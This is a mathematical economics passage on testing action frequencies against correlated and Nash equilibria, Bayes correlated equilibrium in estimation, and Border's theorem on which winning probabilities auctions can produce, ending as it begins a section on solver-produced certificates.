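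When m is below 9/20, the outsider charges row 9 for B, pays column 10 for M, and tells row to replace B with T. This earns 9/2 − 10m. In the original game, where column also has an action R, the second scheme needs a fee of −9 on R as well. This costs nothing because column never plays R. (In the first example in Chambers and colleagues' paper, the table entry for T and R should be 9/2.)

We can also explain the limits without fees. Column is willing to play M only if at least nine tenths of the M's coincide with B. Row plays B half the time, so 9m/10 can't exceed 1/2, which means m can be at most 5/9. Row is willing to play B only if at least nine tenths of the B's coincide with M, so m must be at least 9/20.

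The same reasoning works when row plays T with any frequency r. L and T pay more, so they need to match only a tenth of the time. The marginals fit a correlated equilibrium exactly when

9m ≤ 10(1 − r), 9(1 − r) ≤ 10m, r ≤ 10(1 − m), 1 − m ≤ 10r.

These conditions define a narrow four-sided region around the line where M and B are equally frequent. Most pairs of marginals lie outside it, even though all four action profiles are jointly coherent and so can each occur.

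### Testing for a Nash equilibrium

If the players act independently, the marginals determine the whole joint distribution. We can multiply the frequencies and check the incentive inequalities directly.

Chambers and colleagues' second theorem describes this test in terms of fees. The linear system now requires each q(a) to equal the product of the players' frequencies, rather than fixing only the marginals. Each profile therefore has its own multiplier f(a), and the outsider's fee can depend on the whole profile. The marginals form a Nash equilibrium exactly when no scheme of this kind is profitable.

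There is only one candidate distribution, so this test doesn't need Farkas's alternative. If the distribution violates an incentive inequality, the outsider can recommend the corresponding switch and charge the player's exact gain from it at each profile. The theorem is more useful for comparing the two equilibrium concepts, because it shows that they differ in how finely the outsider can vary the fees.

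For example, suppose both players in the running game use each action half the time. If they choose independently, each profile has probability 1/4. Column gains 9 at TM and loses 1 at BM by switching from M to L, so the outsider can charge 9 at TM and pay 1 at BM. The outsider then earns 9/4 − 1/4 = 2 per round on average, so the frequencies are not a Nash equilibrium. But they fit a correlated equilibrium in which a fair coin toss selects TL or BM. TM then never occurs, and the outsider loses 1/2 per round on average with the same scheme. No scheme with a separate fee for each player's action can be profitable at these marginals.

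### Why finding a Nash equilibrium is not a linear problem

Testing given marginals is easy, but finding marginals that pass means treating both players' frequencies as unknown. Let x(T) be row's probability of T, and y(L) and y(M) column's probabilities. Row's incentive inequality for T is then

x(T) · [9y(L) − y(M)] ≥ 0,

in which unknowns multiply each other.

With two players, the equilibrium conditions become linear once we guess which actions each player uses, because a player's expected payoffs depend only on the opponent's probabilities. With three players, each expected payoff involves products of the two opponents' probabilities, and these products remain after we guess the actions.

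In *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022) describe the Nash equilibria as the points where the polytope of correlated equilibria meets the curved set of all product distributions. In their example of two drivers meeting at a crossing, the polytope has five corners, three of which are Nash equilibria. The polytope of the running game also has five corners, including the game's three Nash equilibria.

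The fair coin between TL and BM showed that the midpoint of two Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium, whereas the midpoint of two solutions of a linear system is always a solution. *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (2026) notes that the midpoint of two product distributions is a product only if they differ in at most one player's strategy.

Sets of Nash equilibria can be much more complicated than in these examples. *Universality Of Nash Equilibria* constructs games whose equilibria reproduce the solutions of systems of polynomial equations, counting only equilibria in which every player uses every action. Two actions per player suffice if the game has enough players.

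### What marginals reveal about collusion

Suppose a regulator finds that two firms in the running game each play their two actions equally often. These frequencies are not a Nash equilibrium, so the regulator might conclude that the firms are secretly coordinating.

But the regulator may have pooled data from different markets. If the firms play TL in half the markets and BM in the others, they play a Nash equilibrium in every market, and TL and BM still each have a combined frequency of one half. The firms could also be responding to something public, such as the season. *Coordination in Noncooperative Multiplayer Matrix Games via Reduced Rank Correlated Equilibria* (2024) notes that every weighted average of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, so pooled Nash play always passes the weaker test.

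The comparison can also fail to detect coordination. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, row plays T and column plays L independently, each with probability 1/10, and each firm's average payoff is 0.9. If the firms instead coordinate on TL one time in ten and on BM otherwise, each firm's action frequencies stay the same but its average payoff doubles to 1.8.

Frequencies that fit no correlated equilibrium also have more than one possible explanation. They rule out equilibrium play of the one-round game that the analyst wrote down, but they could result from collusion, mistakes by the players or errors in the analyst's payoffs. A cartel that punishes cheating in later rounds, for example, can sustain behavior that isn't an equilibrium of a single round. The same threat might lead players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma to always cooperate.

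### Do the fees make economic sense?

The fees in the running game require side payments. When m is above 5/9, column's contract breaks even at TM. At BM, column loses 1 by switching and also owes a fee of 9, while row receives 10. Column would never sign this contract without compensation, so row would have to give column some of the 10. The theorem compares the fees only with the players' total gains.

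It is also unclear where the outsider's earnings of 0.2 per round in the earlier table come from. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so no change of actions can increase the players' combined payoff. The table counts each player's gain from switching alone and ignores the effect on the other player. At TL, column gains 2 by switching to R, but row loses 2.

Nau and McCardle's bets give a more consistent interpretation. The total gain at each profile equals the observer's winnings from the bets with stakes η, so a fee scheme amounts to a set of bets whose average profit is positive under every joint distribution with the observed marginals. The observer can lose in some rounds, whereas ruling out a single profile required bets that never lose. The players must still accept the bets, which raises the difficulties discussed in the last section.

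Adding up different players' gains also assumes a common unit, such as money, but the test works without one. Brandenburg and colleagues prove that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the set of correlated equilibria. If we double the column player's payoffs, halving that player's switching probabilities restores the original inequalities with the same fees.

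### Unknown payoffs and limited data

The analyst needs to know the payoffs. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revealed Information* that if an analyst can choose a person's payoffs and beliefs freely, any action frequencies are consistent with optimal choice, because the person might be indifferent among the actions. Similarly, any action frequencies fit an equilibrium of a game if the analyst can set every payoff to zero.

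If some payoffs are unknown, the observed frequencies can narrow them down. Suppose TL pays both players an unknown amount v instead of 9, row plays T half the time, and column plays M three quarters of the time. The best choice of q again puts as much probability as possible on TL and BM, so TL, TM, BL and BM have probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2. Row's inequality for T requires v/4 ≥ 1/4, and column's for M requires 1/2 ≥ v/4. The frequencies therefore fit a correlated equilibrium exactly when v is between 1 and 2. The problem is linear for a fixed v but nonlinear if we treat v as another unknown, because v then multiplies the unknown probabilities.

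Observed frequencies also come from samples. If column plays M in 58 of 100 rounds and row plays B in 50, the outsider's average income is 9 × 0.58 − 5 = 0.22. This average doesn't prove that the underlying frequencies are outside the permitted range. The sampling error depends on how often B and M coincided, which the analyst can't observe, so a careful test has to allow for the worst case.

Suppose instead that column played M in 75 rounds. Then B and M must have coincided in at least 25 rounds. If they coincided in exactly 25 and the rounds are independent, the standard error of the average income is about 0.8. The average of 1.75 is a little more than two standard errors above zero, which is fairly strong evidence against a correlated equilibrium.

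### Players with information the analyst does not see

Payoffs may also depend on a *state* that the analyst can't observe, such as the demand for a product or the firms' costs. The analyst may not know how much the players know about the state. If the analyst assumes they know too little or too much, sensible behavior can look irrational.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, give a way to avoid this assumption. In a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, a mediator who knows the state recommends an action privately to each player. Let π(a, θ) be the probability that the state is θ and the mediator recommends profile a. If the players have no other information, π has to satisfy two sets of linear conditions:

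- Each state θ has its known prior probability: Σ π(a, θ) over all profiles a equals ψ(θ).
- No player gains on average by replacing aᵢ with b: Σ π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0, summed over a₋ᵢ and θ.

If there is only one state, this is an ordinary correlated equilibrium. If the players already have private information, each incentive inequality must hold separately for every signal a player might have received.

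Bergemann and Morris prove that these distributions are exactly the outcomes of Bayesian equilibria in which the players have at least the information the analyst specifies. An analyst can therefore account for all possible additional information by solving a single linear system.

In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (2013), Bergemann and Morris let the mediator know a state that no player knows, which makes their concept weaker than earlier versions of correlated equilibrium for games with private information. They acknowledge that this would look contrived as a definition of equilibrium on its own, but they include it because the definition would otherwise leave out some outcomes that additional information makes possible.

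The definition describes the joint distribution of actions and states, but an analyst usually sees only the actions. Doval and colleagues study this version of the marginals problem for a single decision maker. In one of their examples, a judge decides whether to grant bail, and the analyst knows how often the judge grants it but not how the decisions relate to the risk of reoffending.

For example, suppose granting bail is worth 1 to the judge if the defendant won't reoffend and −2 if the defendant will, and refusing is worth 0. Granting is then optimal if the judge thinks the probability of reoffending is at most 1/3, and refusing is optimal if it is at least 1/3.

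If the judge grants bail to 60 percent of defendants, at least a third of the other 40 percent must be people who would reoffend, or 2/15 (about 13 percent) of all defendants. At most a third of those granted bail can be reoffenders, so even if everyone denied bail would reoffend, the rate among all defendants is at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 60 percent. For any rate between these limits, some information could explain the judge's decisions.

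If 10 percent of defendants would actually reoffend, Farkas's alternative again provides a certificate, but now the states have prices too. The outsider charges the judge 1 for each refusal, pays the judge 3 for each defendant who would reoffend, and tells the judge to grant bail instead of refusing. For each refused defendant, the switch gains the judge 1 if the defendant would not reoffend and loses 2 if the defendant would, which exactly offsets the outsider's net charge. The outsider's average income per defendant is 0.4 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.1. Because this is positive, no information could make the judge's choices optimal.

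In general, the prior must be a weighted average of beliefs, one for each action, where each belief makes its action optimal and is weighted by how often the person takes that action. Doval and colleagues use this condition to reduce the test to finitely many inequalities. They write out the full list for problems with up to three states. With more states, the same inequalities are necessary but may not be sufficient.

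Knowing something about the judge's information can narrow the range. If the judge can tell exactly who will reoffend, a 60 percent grant rate fits only a reoffending rate of 40 percent. Bergemann and Morris prove a general version of this for games. They define precisely what it means for players to have more information, and show that more information shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria, because a better-informed player has more opportunities to gain by disobeying.

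*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) gives a similar result for one person who makes a series of choices and may learn about the state along the way. Optimal choices can produce the observed frequencies of action sequences if and only if those frequencies are not dominated in a suitable average sense.

With several players, testing each one separately is usually not enough. In matching pennies, we could explain the row player's frequencies and the column player's separately but not together. Doval and colleagues identify an exception, the "ring-network" game, in which player 1 cares only about the state and their own action, and each later player cares only about their own action and the previous player's. The analyst can treat the previous player's action as the state and test each neighboring pair, because no player's choice affects the payoffs of anyone earlier in the chain.

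### Use in estimation

Economists use Bayes correlated equilibrium to estimate payoffs when they don't know what firms know about one another. In *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020) apply it to firms' decisions to enter markets. They assume that each firm knows its own profitability and the distribution of its competitors' profitability, and place no limit on what else it knows. Unlike Chambers and colleagues' regulator, they see which firms entered the same market, but they don't observe part of each firm's profit.

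For each candidate set of payoff parameters, Magnolfi and Roncoroni check whether a Bayes correlated equilibrium could produce the observed market structures. The parameters that pass usually form a range, like the range for v above. Firms may play different equilibria in different markets, but this needs no separate model because an average of Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The pooling that makes collusion hard to detect is therefore useful here. To allow for sampling error, they report confidence sets for the parameters.

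They apply their method to Italian supermarkets and the effect of large malls on them. A rival supermarket group seems to reduce a firm's profits more than a mall does. They compare their results with those under the usual assumption of complete information, that every firm knows its competitors' profitability. That assumption rules out strong competitive effects that their method allows, because firms that can't fully anticipate their competitors' decisions may enter the same market even when competition is costly.

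The difference matters for policy. In markets with a large mall and no other supermarket, the model with complete information predicts that removing the mall would substantially increase the highest possible probability that at least two supermarket groups enter. Under the weaker assumptions, it may or may not have this effect.

Weaker assumptions make the results more reliable but less precise. In a simulated two-player entry game, *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) finds that the range of possible parameters shrinks as assumptions about information get stronger. Bergemann and Morris study a model with many players whose best responses are linear. They show that an analyst who places no restrictions on information can't always tell whether players want to act like the others or differently from them, even with data on both actions and states.

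Other researchers have extended the approach. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) applies it to bidding, and *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) uses it to test hypotheses about what players know. Games that unfold over time are harder to analyze this way. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) notes that finding a Bayes correlated equilibrium of a static game only requires solving a linear program, but the corresponding problem for dynamic games is not convex.

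## Border's theorem: which winning probabilities an auction can produce

Auctions raise a problem much like the one about action frequencies in the last section. A seller has a target probability of winning for each kind of bidder and asks whether any rule for awarding the item can produce those probabilities. There is only one item, so raising one bidder's chances may lower another's.

### Types, allocation rules and reduced forms

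A bidder's *type* is what the bidder privately knows, usually how much they value the item. An *allocation rule* gives each bidder's probability of winning for every combination of types. For each combination, these probabilities add up to at most 1, because the seller has one item and may keep it. The rule's *reduced form* gives the probability that a bidder of each type wins, averaged over the other bidders' types.

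Suppose there are two bidders, each equally likely to have a high type H or a low type L, and their types are independent. The item goes to the higher type, and a coin toss breaks ties. A bidder of type H always wins against L and wins half the time against H, so its probability of winning is 3/4. A bidder of type L always loses to H and wins half the time against L, so its probability of winning is 1/4. The reduced form is (3/4, 1/4).

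Bidders know only their own types when they bid, so a risk-neutral bidder cares only about the average chance of winning and the average payment. Border (2017) adds in *Brief notes on Revenue Equivalence* that when risk-neutral bidders have independent and identically distributed values, the seller's expected revenue depends only on the reduced form.

Reduced forms are also much smaller than allocation rules. With ten bidders and ten types each, an allocation rule needs ten probabilities for each of the ten billion combinations of types, while a reduced form has 100 entries. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2013), in *Generalized Reduced-Form Auctions*, point out that some restrictions, such as limits on what bidders can pay, are easy to check for a reduced form but not for an allocation rule. But many lists of probabilities are not the reduced form of any allocation rule.

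### The theorem for identical bidders

Let N bidders draw their types independently from the same finite set, with probability λ(t) for type t. Border's theorem states that a symmetric auction can give each type t the winning probability P(t) exactly when every set A of types satisfies

N · Σ P(t)λ(t) ≤ 1 − λ(not A)^N,

where the sum runs over the types in A, and λ(not A) is the probability that a bidder's type is outside A.

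The left side is the probability that the winner has a type in A. The right side is the probability that at least one bidder has such a type, since λ(not A)^N is the probability that nobody does. The winner is one of the bidders, so the left side can't exceed the right, and every auction satisfies these inequalities. The harder part of the theorem is that these are the only restrictions. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes them as "obvious" necessary conditions that are also sufficient.

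For the two bidders with types H and L, the conditions are:

| Set A | Condition |
|---|---|
| H | P(H) ≤ 3/4 |
| L | P(L) ≤ 3/4 |
| H and L | P(H) + P(L) ≤ 1 |

The probabilities (0.8, 0.1) violate the condition for H. The item would have to go to a bidder of type H 80 percent of the time, but such a bidder is present only 75 percent of the time. The total is within its limit, because the seller would sell the item only 90 percent of the time.

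The probabilities (3/4, 1/4) satisfy two of the conditions with equality. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (2025) explains that equality for a set of types means the item goes to a bidder whose type is in the set whenever one is present. Equality for H therefore means that H always beats L, and equality for both types together means that the item always sells. So only the rule that the high type wins can produce these probabilities.

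The three conditions and P ≥ 0 define a pentagon, and each of its corners belongs to a simple rule:

| P(H), P(L) | Rule |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | never sell |
| 3/4, 0 | sell only to H |
| 3/4, 1/4 | sell to H if possible, otherwise to L |
| 1/4, 3/4 | sell to L if possible, otherwise to H |
| 0, 3/4 | sell only to L |

Every other point of the pentagon is a weighted average of the corners, so the seller can produce it by choosing among these rules at random with those weights. This proves the theorem for the example. *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) shows that with k types the seller needs at most k + 1 rules, each of which ranks the types in the same order as P, possibly with ties. For example, the seller can produce (0.6, 0.3) by favoring H with probability 0.6, ignoring the types and tossing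 a coin between the bidders with probability 0.3, and keeping the item with probability 0.1.

Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden recount the theorem's history in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem* (2015). In 1984, Eric Maskin and John Riley were designing auctions for risk-averse bidders and needed to know which reduced forms were possible. Steven Matthews proposed the inequalities that same year and conjectured that they were sufficient. Border proved the conjecture in 1991. He calls the inequalities the Maskin–Riley–Matthews condition.

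### A proof by alternatives

Border (2007), in *Reduced form auctions revisited*, gave a second proof that uses a theorem of the alternative. Border's lecture notes work through the case of three bidders and two types, with probabilities λ₁ and λ₂. Write p(1; 12) for the probability that a bidder of type 1 wins when the other two have types 1 and 2, and similarly for the other cases. The six unknowns must produce the desired winning probabilities:

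λ₁²p(1; 11) + 2λ₁λ₂p(1; 12) + λ₂²p(1; 22) = P₁

λ₁²p(2; 11) + 2λ₁λ₂p(2; 12) + λ₂²p(2; 22) = P₂.

They must also be nonnegative and never award more than one item:

| Types present | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3p(1; 11) ≤ 1 | u₃₀ |
| 1, 1, 2 | 2p(1; 12) + p(2; 11) ≤ 1 | u₂₁ |
| 1, 2, 2 | p(1; 22) + 2p(2; 12) ≤ 1 | u₁₂ |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3p(2; 22) ≤ 1 | u₀₃ |

Let −Z₁ and −Z₂ be the multipliers of the two equations. By the mixed form of Farkas's alternative, the system is infeasible exactly when some Z and some u ≥ 0 satisfy one inequality for each unknown,

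3u₃₀ ≥ λ₁²Z₁, u₂₁ ≥ λ₁λ₂Z₁, u₁₂ ≥ λ₂²Z₁,

u₂₁ ≥ λ₁²Z₂, u₁₂ ≥ λ₁λ₂Z₂, 3u₀₃ ≥ λ₂²Z₂,

and one strict inequality,

Z₁P₁ + Z₂P₂ > u₃₀ + u₂₁ + u₁₂ + u₀₃.

If Z₁ or Z₂ is negative, we can replace it with zero without breaking any of these inequalities, so suppose that neither is. The strict inequality is easiest to satisfy when each u is as small as the others allow. The formulas become simpler if we write Z₁ = λ₁z₁ and Z₂ = λ₂z₂. The smallest values are then

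u₃₀ = λ₁³z₁/3, u₂₁ = λ₁²λ₂ · max(z₁, z₂),

u₁₂ = λ₁λ₂² · max(z₁, z₂), u₀₃ = λ₂³z₂/3.

Substituting these and multiplying by 3 gives

3(λ₁P₁z₁ + λ₂P₂z₂) > λ₁³z₁ + (3λ₁²λ₂ + 3λ₁λ₂²) · max(z₁, z₂) + λ₂³z₂.

We can think of z₁ and z₂ as prices that the seller collects when a bidder of type 1 or type 2 wins. The left side is what the seller would collect on average if the probabilities P₁ and P₂ were achievable. The right side is the most the seller can collect on average under any allocation rule, which is achieved by always awarding the item to the type with the highest price among those present. A dual certificate is therefore a list of prices at which the seller would collect more under P than under any allocation rule.

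It remains to show that such prices exist only if one of the theorem's conditions fails. Number the types so that z₁ ≥ z₂. A bidder of type 1 is present with probability 1 − λ₂³, so the right side is (1 − λ₂³)z₁ + λ₂³z₂. We can rearrange the strict inequality as

(z₁ − z₂) · [3λ₁P₁ − (1 − λ₂³)] + z₂ · [3λ₁P₁ + 3λ₂P₂ − 1] > 0.

Neither z₁ − z₂ nor z₂ is negative, so at least one bracket must be positive. If the left bracket is positive, P violates the condition for the set containing only type 1. If the right bracket is positive, P violates the condition for both types together. When P satisfies all the conditions, there is no certificate, and Farkas's alternative guarantees an allocation rule. (Border reaches the same conclusion by considering two cases. In the printed notes, two terms lack a factor of 3, without which the probabilities don't add up to 1.)

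The prices 4 for H and 1 for L show that (0.8, 0.1) is impossible in the two-bidder example. At these prices, the probabilities would yield 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.3, but no rule can yield more than 4 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 3.25. The difference is 3 × (0.8 − 0.75) + 1 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.05. Only the first term is positive, so the prices 1 for H and 0 for L also show that (0.8, 0.1) is impossible.

With more types, we sort them by price and get one bracket for each set of the highest-priced types. Border calls the general theorem "merely an exercise in keeping your subscripts straight". As in the proof that correlated equilibria exist, Farkas's alternative gives the form of a certificate, and a separate argument determines when one exists.

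### Proofs by geometry and by network flow

According to *Implementation of Reduced Form Auction for Asymmetric Bidders with Continuous Asymmetric Types*, Border's 1991 proof relies mainly on a separating hyperplane, like the geometric proof of Farkas's alternative, but in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. It therefore covers infinite sets of types, such as all values between 0 and 1. The 2007 proof is simpler and also covers bidders who differ from one another, but it requires finitely many types.

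Che and colleagues treat the problem as matching supply with demand. In the two-bidder example, each of the four type combinations HH, HL, LH and LL supplies 1/4 of an item, its probability. Each bidder's type H demands P(H)/2, the probability that the bidder has that type and wins. A combination can supply only the types it contains, so HL can supply only bidder 1's type H and bidder 2's type L. The probabilities (0.8, 0.1) require 0.4 for each bidder's type H, or 0.8 in total, but HH, HL and LH can supply only 0.75.

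Border's theorem resembles Hall's marriage theorem, which says that every man can marry a different compatible woman exactly when, for every group of k men, at least k women are each compatible with someone in the group. A theorem about network flows extends Hall's theorem to fractional amounts and implies Border's theorem. The same proof works for correlated types if the right side of each condition is replaced by the actual probability that some bidder has a type in the set.

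The network approach can handle auctions with several units and limits on how many a bidder or group of bidders may receive. Ignoring these limits can make impossible reduced forms look possible. Suppose the seller has three units, each of two bidders may receive at most two, and each has a high type with probability 0.8. Without the limit, high types could average up to 1.8 units each. With it, a high type can get two units against a low type and, on average, 1.5 against another high type, so the average can't exceed 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.6. Che and colleagues' inequalities account for upper and lower limits if the limits fit together in a certain way. Limits on nested groups, such as a cap on each firm and another on all existing firms together, always fit together this way if they can be met.

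*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) applies the theorem to a shared resource that goes to a bidder whenever anyone bids. Each agent's two types are "bids" and "doesn't bid". The agents' total probability of winning must equal the probability that someone bids, and no group's total probability of winning may exceed the probability that someone in the group bids.

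### Why only the highest types need checking

Ten types form 1,023 nonempty sets, but with identical bidders and independent types we need to check only ten of them. Each of the ten contains all the types whose winning probability P(t) is at least some threshold.

To see why, choose the set A for which the left side of Border's condition exceeds the right side by the most, or falls short by the least. Let m be the probability that a bidder's type is outside A. If we remove a type s from A, the difference can't increase, so

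N · λ(s)P(s) ≥ (m + λ(s))^N − m^N ≥ N · λ(s)m^(N−1).

Adding a type t that is outside A can't increase the difference either, which gives

N · λ(t)P(t) ≤ m^N − (m − λ(t))^N ≤ N · λ(t)m^(N−1).

So every type in A wins with probability at least m^(N−1), which is the chance that none of the N − 1 rivals has a type in A. Every other type wins with at most this probability. With two or more bidders, the last step of the upper line is strict, so A contains exactly the types above a threshold.

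The shortcut fails when types are correlated. Che and colleagues give an example with these type probabilities:

| | Bidder 2 low | Bidder 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1 low** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Bidder 1 high** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose bidder 2 should always win with a high type and win with probability 0.1 with a low one, while bidder 1 should win with probability 0.27 with either type. These probabilities satisfy all the threshold conditions, but no auction can produce them. Bidder 1 can win only when bidder 2's type is low, and when bidder 1's type is low, that happens only one time in six, so bidder 1 can't win with probability 0.27.

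Bidders who differ from one another need separate sets. If bidder i has type t with probability fᵢ(t) and should then win with probability Pᵢ(t), the condition for sets A₁, …, A_N is

Σᵢ Σ fᵢ(t)Pᵢ(t) ≤ 1 − Πᵢ(1 − fᵢ(Aᵢ)),

where the inner sum runs over the types in Aᵢ, and fᵢ(Aᵢ) is the probability that bidder i's type is in Aᵢ. With independent types, thresholds are still enough, but each bidder can have a different one. Ten bidders with ten types each have about ten billion combinations of thresholds.

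Using the same threshold for every bidder would be simpler but can miss a violation. Consider these two bidders:

| | Probability of type | Should win | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1 strong** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bidder 1 weak** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Bidder 2 strong** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Bidder 2 weak** | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Bidder 1 always wins when strong, which happens half the time, so bidder 2's strong type can win at most 50 percent of the time, not the proposed 60 percent. The condition for the two strong types therefore fails, because a strong type would win with probability 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68, but at least one bidder is strong with probability only 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Checking only the sets of types whose winning probabilities meet a common threshold would miss this violation. A threshold of 0.6, low enough to include bidder 2's strong type, also includes bidder 1's weak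 type, and the conditions for all the sets formed by common thresholds hold.

Cai and colleagues solve this by multiplying each type's winning probability by the chance that the same bidder has a type that wins no more often. The two strong types have the highest products, listed in the last column of the table, and applying a threshold of 0.6 to the products reveals the violation. The method needs at most one condition for each type of each bidder, which in the larger example means at most 100 conditions instead of ten billion.

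Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, prove a similar result for a continuous range of types. Let u be the fraction of a bidder's types that lie below a given type, and suppose that higher types never have lower chances of winning. The conditions then need to be checked only along the single curve where u times the winning probability is the same for every bidder. For example, suppose bidder i's winning probability is u^(1/αᵢ − 1), with αᵢ between 0 and 1. Then αᵢ is bidder i's overall chance of winning, and an auction can produce these probabilities exactly when the αᵢ add up to at most 1.

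If the conditions hold with equality along the entire curve, the reduced form is an extreme point, which means it is not an average of two other achievable reduced forms. Exactly one allocation rule then produces it. That rule gives each bidder a score, u times the winning probability, and the highest positive score wins. A higher type never lowers a bidder's chance of winning under such a rule, so with suitable payments, truthful reporting is each bidder's best choice whatever the others report. Andreyanov and colleagues use this to give another proof of a 2010 result by Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent, that the seller can produce any achievable reduced form of this kind with an auction in which truthful reporting is always best.

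The same conditions apply to a problem about information. Suppose an employer promotes at most one of several candidates and gives each a private hint about the decision, with the hints independent of one another. If we treat each hint as a type, the candidate's resulting belief about being promoted is a winning probability. Andreyanov and colleagues credit He and coauthors with showing that inequalities like Border's describe which beliefs are possible.

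### The best auction as a linear program

A seller looking for the most profitable auction also has to choose payments and give bidders a reason to report their types honestly. Gopalan and colleagues combine all of these requirements into one linear program.

Return to the two bidders, and suppose the item is worth 3 to type H and 1 to type L. Let m(H) and m(L) be their expected payments. Each bidder has each type half the time, so the seller's expected revenue is m(H) + m(L). The seller maximizes this subject to Border's conditions and these inequalities:

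| Requirement | Inequality |
|---|---|
| H does not gain by reporting L | 3P(H) − m(H) ≥ 3P(L) − m(L) |
| L does not gain by reporting H | P(L) − m(L) ≥ P(H) − m(H) |
| H is willing to take part | 3P(H) − m(H) ≥ 0 |
| L is willing to take part | P(L) − m(L) ≥ 0 |

Adding the top inequality to twice the bottom one gives

m(H) + m(L) ≤ 3P(H) − P(L).

Since P(H) ≤ 3/4 and P(L) ≥ 0, revenue can't exceed 9/4. The seller earns this much by charging 3 and selling only to type H, and so keeps the item a quarter of the time. Selling to L when no H is present would bring in a little from L but force the seller to charge H less.

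If the item is worth 2 to type L, the same steps give a bound of 3P(H) + P(L). This equals 2P(H) + [P(H) + P(L)], which is at most 2 × 3/4 + 1 = 5/2. The seller reaches 5/2 with the rule that the high type wins. The multipliers 2 and 1 on Border's conditions prove that no other auction does better.

We can solve these examples without a linear program by using Roger Myerson's 1981 result that the seller should award the item to the bidder with the highest positive "virtual value". These values are the coefficients of P(H) and P(L) in the bounds, which are 3 and −1 in the first example and 3 and 1 in the second.

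The linear program is more useful when no such formula is available, as with several different items. Cai and colleagues study bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. An allocation of several items is then achievable exactly when each item's winning probabilities are achievable separately. A bidder's chance of winning one item may still depend on how much they value the others, and the truth-telling inequalities connect the items. This gives an algorithm that finds the most profitable auction in time polynomial in the numbers of bidders, items and types.

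Border's conditions still describe which winning probabilities are possible when revenue isn't linear in them. Andreyanov and colleagues consider bidders who can invest before the auction to make the item more valuable to themselves. Every bidder with a chance of winning invests, but only the winner benefits from the investment. In their example with one strong and two weak bidders, Myerson's rule earns about 0.461, while always selling to the strong bidder earns 0.467. The best auction earns 0.474 by favoring the strong bidder but letting weak bidders win when their types are high enough.

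### Where no comparably simple list exists

The achievable reduced forms of any finite problem of this kind form a polytope, so some finite list of linear inequalities always describes them. Border's list is special because its inequalities are easy to recognize and check. Gopalan and colleagues call a result a "generalized Border's theorem" if it provides a list with three properties:

- The inequalities describe exactly the achievable reduced forms.
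- A fast algorithm can tell whether a given inequality is on the list.
- Each inequality is short enough to check quickly, although the list itself may be exponentially long.

They show that even very simple problems probably have no such list. Suppose a town decides whether to build a bridge. Resident i values it at either 0 or a known amount aᵢ, with equal probability and independently of the others. The reduced form gives the probability that the town builds the bridge, conditional on each resident's value taken separately.

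Suppose the town should build the bridge half the time overall, and with probability 0.7 when any given resident wants it. With two residents, it can do this by building with probability 0.8 if both want the bridge, 0.6 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Raising 0.7 to 0.8 would require a probability of at least 1.2 when both want it, which is impossible. With many residents, telling which cases are possible becomes very hard.

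Prices help explain how the bridge differs from an auction. To check a price certificate for an auction, we need the average of the highest price among the types present, which is easy to calculate once the prices are sorted. For the bridge, every resident's price counts at once, so we need the average of the total price over the cases where that total is positive. This average depends on the distribution of a sum that can take up to 2ⁿ values for n residents.

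The same difficulty arises in calculating the town's maximum revenue. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it is half the average of

|±a₁ ± a₂ ± … ± aₙ|

over all choices of signs. Computing this average exactly is at least as hard as counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. This counting problem is complete for the class #P, which means that an efficient way to solve it would also solve a huge range of other counting problems.

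The bridge problem has no generalized Border's theorem unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses, and a standard conjecture in complexity theory is that it does not. With such a theorem, one could show that a reduced form is impossible by pointing to a violated inequality on the list, and an algorithm could then find the maximum revenue by repeatedly testing reduced forms. This would make the maximum revenue so much easier to compute that the hierarchy would collapse.

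The best decision rule is nevertheless simple. The town should build when the amounts aᵢ of the residents who want the bridge add up to more than the amounts of those who don't. This rule is easy to follow, but it is hard to calculate exactly how much it earns on average.

Gopalan and colleagues prove similar results for auctions in which each bidder wants one particular pair of items, and for auctions of several different items in which each bidder can receive at most one. The second problem does have a tractable list if the items are identical. Cai and colleagues later developed approximate versions of Border's theorem for many of the harder problems. With these, one can compute an auction in which a bidder can gain at most a small amount ε by lying and the seller's revenue is within ε of the maximum.

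## Finding and checking certificates by computer

### How a solver produces a certificate

Elimination can generate too many inequalities to be practical, so linear programming software decides feasibility in another way. Take a system Ax = b, x ≥ 0, and multiply equations by −1 where necessary to make every entry of b nonnegative. Then add a nonnegative error term to each equation and make the total error as small as possible:

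minimize r₁ + … + rₘ subject to Ax + r = b, x ≥ 0, r ≥ 0.

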